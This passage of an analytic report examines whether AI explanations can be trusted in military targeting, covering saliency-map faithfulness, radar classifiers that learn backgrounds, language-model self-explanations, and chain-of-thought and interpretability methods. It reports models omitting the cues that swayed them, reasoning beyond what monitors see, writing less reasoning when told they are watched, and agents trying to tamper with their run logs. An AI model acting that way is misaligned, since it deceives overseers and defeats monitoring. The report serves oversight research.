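The average is (24 + 24 + 17 + 42 + 71 + 71) / 6 = 41.5 points. The same calculation gives 33 points for the background and 13.5 for the shadow, and the three add up to the 88 points between 10% and 98%. The background, which is the ground around the vehicle, therefore gets more than a third of the credit. A different figure for the black picture would shift all three contributions by the same amount.

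Here the payoff is accuracy over a whole test set, but engineers usually apply the formula to the score of one picture. Dividing the picture into three parts means scoring eight versions of it. Twenty parts would require more than a million versions, so programs such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample of them.

### Counterfactuals and concepts

To find a *counterfactual* explanation, a program searches for the picture x′ that gets a different label from the original picture x while minimising d(x, x′), a measure of the difference between them. If erasing the tube changes the label from "launcher" to "other", the label depended on the tube. If the label changes when the sand is replaced with grass, the network has a flaw, because its label depended on the background.

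Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the network on it, which is an advantage over a heat map. But the smallest change that alters the network's decision is often a faint speckle that people can't see. Engineers therefore restrict the search to realistic pictures, usually with an image generator, so the answer depends partly on which pictures the generator can produce. There may also be several answers, and a program that reports only one, such as the missing tube, may leave out another, such as the sand.

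*Concept-based* methods test whether a concept that people choose, such as "sand", affects the network's output. In the best-known one, TCAV, engineers collect pictures with and without sand and find the direction *v* in the network's features that best separates them. For each launcher picture, they calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the launcher score *s*, which it does if the gradient of *s* with respect to the features, multiplied by *v*, is positive. If it is positive for 90% of launcher pictures, but for only about half of them when *v* is replaced by random directions, sand probably affects the launcher score. The method covers only concepts that someone thought to test. The engineers also need pictures of sand without launchers and of launchers without sand, or the direction may represent both.

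### Models built to be readable

Some engineers would avoid the problem by building a model that people can read, such as a points system whose total an operator could recompute by hand. The system might give a vehicle three points for a launch tube and two for eight wheels, subtract four for a tank-shaped trailer, and flag any total of four or more.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of using readable models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin argues that an explanation added afterwards cannot match the network on every input, because if it did, it could replace the network. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues summarise the argument in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, writing that such explanations are only summary statistics about how predictions relate to features. Rudin also warns that a wrongly classified picture can have much the same saliency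 map as a correctly classified one. Rudin rejects the claim that readable models must be less accurate. Many different models often perform about equally well on the same data, so one of them may well be readable.

One objection to using a readable model is that it usually still needs a deep network to find the launch tube in the pixels, so people can read only the steps after that. Another is that a readable model may lead to more deaths if it mistakes more tankers for launchers. Bauer and colleagues, most of whom work at Sandia National Laboratories, take a middle position. They hold that explanations sometimes but not always match what a model does, and recommend measuring how far to trust them.

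Rudin's case for interpretable models is much stronger for a system like Lavender than for the launcher classifier. A person can understand an input like frequent changes of address, so a readable scoring formula is at least possible, and an army should have to show that an opaque one does better. For images, the army should build both an interpretable classifier and an opaque one and compare their errors.

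### Testing whether a map is faithful

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it identifies what drove the output. One test of faithfulness is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend on anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues, whose 2018 work Bauer and colleagues cite, found that some widely used methods fail this test. Passing it is only weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a map that marked the least important regions would also change with the weights.

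The deletion test hides the marked regions, brightest first, and records how fast the network's confidence falls. Testers report the area under the confidence curve, where a lower number means a faster fall, and compare it with the result of hiding regions in random order. *Learn to Rank* (2026) also runs the test in reverse, removing the least marked regions first, which should lower confidence only slightly.

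The result depends heavily on what fills the holes. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran deletion tests on a network that classifies breast scans. These are their results for random order and two of the methods:

| What replaced the hidden regions | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
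| The scan's own darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Nothing (the network skips the region) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

A tester who filled the regions with black would conclude that both methods are about as good as chance, but both do clearly better when the network skips the regions instead. The black was darker than anything in a real scan, so it probably disrupted the network wherever it was placed. The network was right only 57% of the time, and the methods might rank differently on another network, but the effect of the filling is hard to dismiss.

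In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. LIME and SHAP also hide patches, so they would attribute the diagnosis to those irrelevant patches. Sridhar, Xue and Wong propose adding a small correction to the network's outputs, fitted so that its answers on scans with hidden patches match its answers on whole scans. The correction improved both methods' explanations of brain scans, but these explain the network with the correction, and the hospital is using the network without it.

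The radar calculation has the same weakness. A radar shadow is already dark, so blacking it out changes the picture very little, and Belloni and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the high accuracy without it. The shadow may therefore contribute more than 13.5 points. Their 34% accuracy for the vehicle alone is also a poor measure of how much information the vehicle contains. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), networks trained on pictures that showed only a square around the vehicle reached 98.5%. The square included a little of the surroundings, but most of the difference is probably because Belloni's network was never trained on vehicles against a black background.

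Retraining removes that problem, but it measures what a new network can learn from the pictures, whereas an investigator wants to know what the existing network used.

A dishonest supplier could also exploit these tests. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) describe models that make the same predictions on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that explanation methods create. A supplier can use such a model to hide its use of a forbidden feature, and the usual quality tests may rate the false explanation highly. The researchers' test uses only real data and checks whether the features marked as important are enough to predict the model's output. It caught every such deception in their experiments, which used tabular data rather than images.

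### Why methods disagree

Rawal and colleagues also used four methods to explain a single prediction, that a patient had diabetes. The gradient method ranked a measure of family history first, while SHAP ranked blood glucose first. SHAP counted body mass index as evidence against diabetes, but LIME and the fourth method counted it as evidence for diabetes. In a larger comparison by Krishna and colleagues, which Sarpong and Commey cite, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

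Radar researchers have also reached different conclusions about whether their classifiers rely on the background. In *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) concluded from heat maps that the background played no role in how their network classified MSTAR vehicles. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing had used Grad-CAM on another network and found that it relied on the background for six of the ten vehicles. Both findings may be right for the networks tested, so a weapons reviewer can't cite either one to establish whether a new network relies on the background.

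Some disagreement is unavoidable because a feature's contribution is always measured against a reference. Sarpong and Commey give a minimal example, a score that is the product of two features. Suppose the launcher score is *t* × *g*, where *t* is 1 if the picture contains a tube and *g* is 1 if it contains sand. A launcher on sand scores 1. The Shapley formula splits the credit equally between the tube and the sand if the reference is a picture with neither, but gives it all to the sand if the reference is a launcher on grass. Both answers are correct, but a heat map on an operator's screen does not normally show which reference was used.

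Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for reasonably flexible models, some explanation methods can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond if a feature changed. Their theorem covers methods, including Shapley values, in which the features' contributions add up to the whole change in output and the explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations.

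If sand is the only feature, and the score is 0 with no sand and 5 with the sand in this picture, the sand's contribution has to be 5. This is true even if the score peaked at 8 with less sand and adding more would lower it.

An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model, that is, match it, even if the model doesn't work as the world does. Oh and Jin (2026) describe this limit for scientific research in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. If a classifier mistook a drainpipe on a flatbed lorry for a launch tube, a faithful map would highlight the drainpipe, and the operator would see a bright tube exactly where a launch tube should be.

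### A test at three hospitals

Explanations would be most useful to an operator if the maps for wrong flags looked different from the maps for correct ones. Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report such a difference in *PAHD*, a study with the US Army Research Laboratory. When their network classified MSTAR vehicles correctly, the important pixels lay mainly on the vehicle and its shadow, and when it erred, they lay on the background. But they show only a few example images and don't report how often this pattern held. In both errors they show in detail, the top two labels also had similar confidence scores (46% against 39%, and 27% against 25%), so the scores alone would have given some warning.

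In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested the idea on a much larger scale in medicine. They examined DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, which divides the picture into patches and compares them with each other. Both networks look for conditions such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, and both learned from radiographs taken at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers then tested them on radiographs from other NIH patients, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi, which they counted as one site. Each network made 303,768 decisions on 25,554 radiographs, and between 47% and 66% of its flags at each site were wrong.

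Radiologists outlined the area of each of 520 findings at Stanford. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% of the time for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point by hand, marked one inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

To see whether the maps could reveal errors, they needed a number for each map that a hospital could compute without knowing the right answer. They chose *anatomical enrichment*:

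E = (share of the map's brightness inside the chest) / (share of the picture that the chest covers)

If 80% of a map's brightness lies in a chest that covers half the picture, E is 1.6. An evenly bright map has an E of 1. If errors came from relying on the wrong part of the picture, wrong flags should have a lower E than correct ones.

Enrichment mostly did not distinguish right flags from wrong ones. For the convolutional network, its median was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both. The next table compares enrichment with confidence, here meaning how far the score was above the network's threshold. The first two columns give the AUROC for ranking right flags above wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing. The last two give the change in AUROC when the researchers added enrichment to a detector that already used confidence and the network's consistency on mirrored pictures. They had fitted the detector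 at NIH.

| Hospital | Confidence, convolutional | Enrichment, convolutional | Change from adding enrichment, convolutional | Change, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.0022 | +0.0002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.0087 | +0.0048 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.0233 | +0.0017 |

The largest measured gain for flags was 0.0048. Allowing for sampling error, the researchers could rule out any gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

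In Hanoi, adding the maps made the convolutional network's error detector clearly worse. At NIH, among flags of equal confidence, those with maps concentrated on the chest had been wrong slightly more often, so the detector learned to treat such maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, comparable flags with such maps were wrong less often. LIME and SHAP showed the same reversal as Grad-CAM, so it was not specific to one method. Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of conditions, because a map's concentration on the chest was only weakly related to errors within any single condition at either site.

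Refitting the detector with local labels did not improve the detection of wrong flags at any site. It improved the detection of missed findings at Stanford, and for the convolutional network in Hanoi, by 0.024 to 0.052. Confidence, which required no refitting, was more useful. Keeping the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags in Hanoi cut the share of wrong ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment cut it only to 50.3%.

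Both networks' Grad-CAM maps changed completely when the researchers randomised the weights, so the maps depended on what the networks had learned. The maps still failed to identify the errors.

The study is limited by its coarse measure. Enrichment measures only whether the brightness lies in the chest, where almost every true or false finding lies too. A radiologist looking at the map might notice more, but the researchers did not test this. They also did not try any methods designed specifically for transformers.

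### From chests to vehicles

Part of the result is arithmetic and applies to any picture. Many networks compute a score by averaging each of the last layer's grids and adding up the averages with fixed weights. For those networks, the cells of the full Grad-CAM map, before the program removes negative values, add up to the score minus a constant. The map therefore adds only the location of the evidence already in the score. When a network confidently mistakes a tanker under netting for a launcher, the strong evidence behind that score can come from the same part of the picture as it would for a real launcher.

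A chest fills much of a radiograph, but a lorry may cover only 2% of a reconnaissance picture, which leaves far more room for a map to highlight the wrong place. Misplaced highlights might therefore be a better warning for vehicles than for chests. They would not help with the classifier that learned sand, though, because it also relies on sand when it correctly flags a launcher. The map would highlight sand in the desert whether the flag was right or wrong.

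The sensor affects both what a heat map shows and how easily an operator can judge it. Belloni and colleagues note that an untrained person cannot tell different targets apart in radar images, so few operators could judge whether a radar heat map looks sensible. In *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data*, Bayer and Münch (2021) found that maps of the same road scenes differed between infrared and visible light. Any rule about what a good map looks like would therefore have to be tested separately for each sensor.

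An army could repeat the hospital test on its own classifier. It would need a few hundred flags from each of two regions, along with the outline and true identity of every vehicle. If the classifier's confidence score and the share of the map's brightness that falls on the vehicle together predict correct flags in the second region no better than the score alone, the map should not count as a reason to believe a flag.

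### Finding shortcuts across many pictures

Explanation methods work better when engineers use them to study a network instead of a single decision. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023) describes a network that separated thermal images of healthy newborns from those of patients with 94.7% accuracy. The explanation maps centred mostly on the babies, but they also showed a strong influence from incubators, breathing equipment and measuring devices, which usually surrounded the sick babies. One such map could be due to chance, but the same pattern across many images is evidence that the network used the equipment as a shortcut.

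The best-documented case of a classifier relying on the background comes from military radar. Belloni and colleagues' network recognized 70% of the pictures of one armoured personnel carrier, the BTR-70, when only the background was visible, and 6% when only the vehicle was. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, calculated Shapley values for eight networks on MSTAR and found that the background's contribution ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the highest background contribution also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen it.

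A person looking at the pictures might not suspect this, because the backgrounds are all flat grassland. Li and colleagues note that the height, density and moisture of the grass can affect the radar return. They also found that the ratio of vehicle brightness to background brightness differed between vehicle types, and that the differences were much the same in the training and test pictures. When they evened out this ratio, the background's share in the classifier's decisions fell. That result is better evidence of a cause than any heat map.

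Shaya then measured how accurate a network could be using the shortcut alone. Networks trained and tested on MSTAR pictures with the central 96 by 96 pixels removed, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide, still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer set with 40 kinds of civilian vehicle, accuracy with the vehicle removed was 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images did better without the vehicle, although its accuracy on whole pictures was almost the same.

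These figures show how much the background can help a network, but a network that can see the vehicle may use the background less. When the scene changes, the background can lower accuracy. Shaya trained networks on two simple landscapes and tested them on three cluttered ones, and accuracy on whole pictures fell to 22.8%. Networks that saw only a square around the vehicle scored eight points higher, at 30.8%, but still got more than two-thirds of the answers wrong.

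## Explaining the output of a language model

An image classifier outputs only a label, so engineers have to work out the reasons for it. A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, will write out reasons when asked, but it produces them in the same way as any other text. It splits the text so far into short pieces called tokens, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure does not guarantee that the model's explanation describes what led to its answer.

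Suppose an intelligence officer gives a language model eight reports about a warehouse and asks whether it is an ammunition depot. The model answers yes, citing lorries that arrive at night and a new second fence. One of the reports, which is six years old, states that the building is a depot, but the model's explanation omits it. The officer needs to know whether the model would have answered yes without the old report, because the building may have changed hands since.

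### Language models at the Pentagon

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Claude was also part of classified systems the US military used in the Iran war. The next step may be software agents that carry out plans as well as propose them, which the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", according to Just Security. These accounts establish that the military uses language models to help plan operations, but not whether a model chose any particular target or how often officers followed its advice.

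In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the terms of use. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use, while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk. Amodei granted that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability.

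On 26 February, the day of Amodei's statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote in a post that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (quoted in NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*). He also wrote that no company would dictate how the department makes operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later gave a fuller argument on a podcast covered by SecurityWeek. He described a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a human operator to tell what to shoot at. He thought an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space. He said Anthropic had offered exceptions for cases like this, but that the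 Pentagon cannot predict every use it will want over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of this account.

The two sides mean different things by "reliable". Amodei was talking about a model's errors, whereas Michael wanted a "reliable, steady partner", meaning a supplier that would not withdraw or restrict its product halfway through a programme. Both kinds of reliability are reasonable to want in a weapon, but neither Amodei's statement nor Michael's examples include an error rate.

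On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found enough evidence for the Pentagon's view that it might not be able to depend on Claude in operations, given the limits Anthropic had built into the model and the contract dispute. A separate August ruling in Anthropic's favor remained in effect, and the company said it was considering further review. None of this litigation addresses whether a model's answers are correct or whether its explanations are true.

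### The model's own account

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. They gave a model a short description of a case, such as a heart patient, and had it answer a yes-or-no question and explain its answer. They then chose a second real patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Another language model, the predictor, guessed how the first model would answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

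If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the researchers' measure is:

normalized simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, meaning the explanation removed 30% of the predictor's errors. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made the predictor less accurate.

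The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which covered three medical conditions, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. They averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points in plain accuracy.

Much of that help did not depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations from models in other families (the five families included Claude 4.5 and GPT-5) that had given the same answer. The average gain for each family was then between 28% and 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for self-explanations, so explanations from other families provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining tenth, which appeared in all five families and suggests that models have some access to their own workings.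 This would not reassure an officer much, because most of what the explanation offers is what any competent reader would guess from the question and the answer.

In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, for example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving it into four women. It let the men die and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved despite that principle, so the four men died in both versions.

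The gain was lowest on these dilemmas, at 6%, and highest on diabetes, at 43%. Military questions probably span that range. Whether a warehouse is a depot is a factual question, closer to a diagnosis. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is closer to the dilemmas, where the explanations barely improved prediction.

The study used short yes-or-no cases, and the predictors were programs rather than officers. The models also had no obvious reason to misreport anything. Mayne and colleagues warn that a good average may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee.

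Other researchers have planted cues in prompts to influence a model's answer, then checked whether its explanation mentions them. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used cues such as sample questions whose right answer was always "(A)". The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36%, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned them, instead giving plausible arguments for the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues point out that such cues sway newer models less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. When a cue does sway a newer model, the model's explanation may still not mention it.

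The officer can run a similar test in the warehouse case by removing the old report and asking again. One repeat isn't enough, because the model picks tokens partly at random and its answer can change even when the input doesn't. If the model answers "depot" in nine runs out of ten with the old report and two out of ten without it, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The old report therefore affected the answer, even if the model's explanation didn't mention it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because if two reports are each enough to produce the answer, removing either one changes nothing.

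### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models write a *chain of thought*, often thousands of words of reasoning, before they answer. This text is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model computes its answer from all the preceding text, including the chain of thought. If the model writes early on that the old report is out of date, that sentence can affect the answer.

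But a model can also reach its answer through computation that its chain of thought doesn't show. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. An officer who checked the chain of thought for this kind of influence would have missed it in most of these cases.

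*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) nevertheless recommended that developers monitor models' written reasoning, calling the method promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning, which made the fragility seem less pressing.

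By December the outlook for monitoring was worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

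AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI tested solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models leave content out without being told to.

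OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, suggests why unwritten reasoning is growing. The paper reports that a model's ability to reason without writing it down improves as the model gets better at predicting text in its first stage of training, and with some changes in the network's design. Later training by trial and reward, and training on text from other models, can increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring to get harder as models improve. Developers are unlikely to give up better text prediction, the main thing they pay for in that first stage, for a more complete record of a model's reasoning.

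An investigator can still use the chain of thought, but mostly to identify what influenced the answer, not to rule influences out. If the text reads "report 4 is old, but it settles the question", the investigator has a strong lead and can test it by removing report 4. If the text never mentions report 4, that is only weak evidence that the report played no part, and it gets weaker with each generation of models. AISI's 40-minute figure comes from mathematics problems, so it can't be applied directly to intelligence reports. But a trained analyst would need less time than that to decide whether eight short reports describe a depot, and a recent model may well be able to do it without writing out any reasoning.

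Some vendors have shown customers only a summary of the chain of thought, so an army needs a contract that gives it the original text, along with the prompt, the documents and the model version. It should store these where the model cannot alter them. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own runs, although their reasoning stayed readable in those cases and an outside evaluator found no sign that any agent had succeeded in altering it. OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, so an army that mentions the inspection in the prompt may get a shorter record.

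### Looking inside the network

In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers try to work out the steps of a model's computation from the network's internal numbers, without relying on the text it produces. An engineer might work out what a chip does from its circuits in a similar way.

The first difficulty is that single numbers inside a language model rarely mean anything. At each layer, the network represents a token by a list of thousands of numbers, and it spreads each concept over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. If x is the list, the autoencoder computes:

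f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Here f contains the strength of each feature, most of them zero, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from the features. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild x from the first two with strengths 3 and 4, a total of 7, or from the third alone with strength 5. Both reconstructions are exact, so only the second term differs, and it favours the single feature. Researchers then read the passages in which that feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "Texas". In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from one of its models, and fewer than 300 of them were active on an average token.

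A list of active features resembles a list of suspects. To find out which features led to which, researchers draw an *attribution graph*:

1. They train a relative of the autoencoder, called a transcoder, to imitate the calculations in the network's layers using features that people can name.
2. They run one prompt and record which features are active. They add correction terms for whatever the imitation gets wrong, so that the final output matches the real model's.
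3. They calculate how much each feature contributed directly to each later one, by multiplying its strength by the weight of the connection between them.
4. They delete the weak connections, group similar features and read what is left.
5. They return to the real model, strengthen or suppress a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in March 2025. The prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku completed it with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, the word "capital" activated features for naming a capital, and together these activated features for saying "Austin". A weaker path ran directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California,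 the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a heat map over a picture, because the researchers predicted a particular new answer and got it.

The same study shows why the model's explanation of its own answer needs checking. When the model added 36 and 59, one path in the graph estimated the sum and another computed its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

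The researchers reported that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only part of the computation. Reading one took a person several hours for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the officer's eight reports might total several thousand. The team would also need the model's weights, which the vendor of a commercial model normally does not release. For now, the method suits developers, or an investigator who has a cooperative vendor and months to work on one disputed output.

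Simpler methods sometimes detect problems better than features do. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that detectors built on sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler ones at recognising harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders as a result. But simple detectors need labelled examples of a problem, while a dictionary of features might reveal one that nobody thought to label.

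A newer approach trains language models to describe internal information in words. Mayne and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which this training made the descriptions more accurate. Asking a model a question could replace hours of reading graphs. But the answer is again fluent text, and somebody has to test whether it is faithful.

### Predicting errors from confidence and agreement

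The officer could use a warning that the answer is likely to be wrong, even without knowing why the model called the warehouse a depot. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model how sure it is. Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that models mostly gave confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, which leaves little room to separate good answers from bad ones. Training can improve this, but Mayne and colleagues describe the consensus on language models' calibration as "inconsistent". In their own early experiments, higher stated confidence was associated with more useful explanations, which is a modest reason to pay attention to it.

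Agreement between repeated answers has worked better. Farquhar and colleagues showed how to measure it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The program asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "it stores shells" and "an ammunition depot" count as the same answer. If a share pₖ of the answers falls in group *k*, the *semantic entropy* is:

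H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

H is 0 if all ten answers agree, and about 0.61 if seven are "depot" and three are "furniture store". The officer can tell from a high value that the answer depends partly on luck.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.69. The questions covered general knowledge, biomedicine and arithmetic, and the models are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to how well the measure would work for a current model reading intelligence reports. An army would have to repeat the test on its own questions.

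Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one run to the next. It cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. If the six-year-old report leads the model to answer "depot" in every run, all ten answers agree and H is 0, as it would be if all ten were right. Running one model ten times on the same eight reports is much more like asking one analyst ten times than asking ten analysts. A different model may help a little, but its input would still include the six-year-old report.

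### What a fluent rationale is worth

The officer can check each claim in the explanation against the reports. If reports 3 and 5 describe lorries at night and a second fence, the officer has two facts that hold however the network arrived at its answer. Whether they are enough to support that answer depends on how ordinary warehouses are used, since a furniture wholesaler may also take deliveries at night and put up a fence after a burglary. If report 5 does not mention a fence, the officer has found an error in the explanation within a couple of minutes, which is just as useful.

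The officer cannot infer that the list is complete. The old report may have determined the answer without appearing in the explanation or the chain of thought, so the officer should look through the inputs for anything stale or doubtful and rerun the question without it. Twenty runs take a few minutes. There is time for that when planning tomorrow's strike, but perhaps not when a convoy is about to leave.

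Good writing also does not make the answer more likely to be right. To judge how far to trust the word "depot", the officer needs to know how often the model was right on similar past questions whose answers someone later confirmed on the ground. Without such a record, the officer can ask the same model for the best case that the building is a furniture warehouse. It will probably write that case just as fluently from the same eight reports.

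## How operators use warnings and explanations

A warning or an explanation is useful to an operator only if it leads to better decisions. The standard is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting a system's outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Automation bias makes people accept too many wrong outputs. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, makes them reject outputs despite good evidence that the system is reliable.

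It is tempting to ask instead whether operators trust the system more. Suppose an operator reviews the launcher classifier's 140 most confident flags, of which 80 are right and 60 are wrong. These invented results show what two different explanations might do:

| Display | Right flags accepted, of 80 | Wrong flags accepted, of 60 | All flags accepted | Share of accepted flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
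| No explanation | 56 | 18 | 74 | 76% |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 42 | 114 | 63% |
| Useful explanation | 72 | 12 | 84 | 86% |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance the most, so it would score highest in a survey about trust, but it also more than doubles the number of wrong flags that the operator accepts.

Counting correct decisions can also mislead. Without an explanation, the operator judges 98 of the 140 flags correctly, and the persuasive explanation lowers this to 90. If 130 of the flags had been right and the operator had accepted the same shares of right and wrong flags as before, the persuasive explanation would have raised the number of correct decisions from 98 to 120, because it makes the operator agree more often with a classifier that is usually right. A study therefore has to report operators' decisions on right and wrong outputs separately.

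### What explanations did to people's decisions

DARPA ran a large research programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Its teams built systems that explained their outputs and tested them on more than 10,000 people, mostly online. *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations. However, explanations improved users' performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. Some teams found that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. Armies would want this result to hold, but it came from particular tasks and displays, and later experiments with other tasks often found the reverse.

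In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answer questions from the American law school admission test. A program about as accurate as the participants gave them advice, and some participants also saw explanations of the advice. People with the advice were more accurate than either people or the program alone, but adding explanations did not improve accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, like the persuasive explanation in the table.

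People who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a simple model's formula were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large error on an unusual apartment, apparently because the formula gave them too much to look at. An operator who has learned how a classifier usually behaves could similarly miss its mistake in an unusual case.

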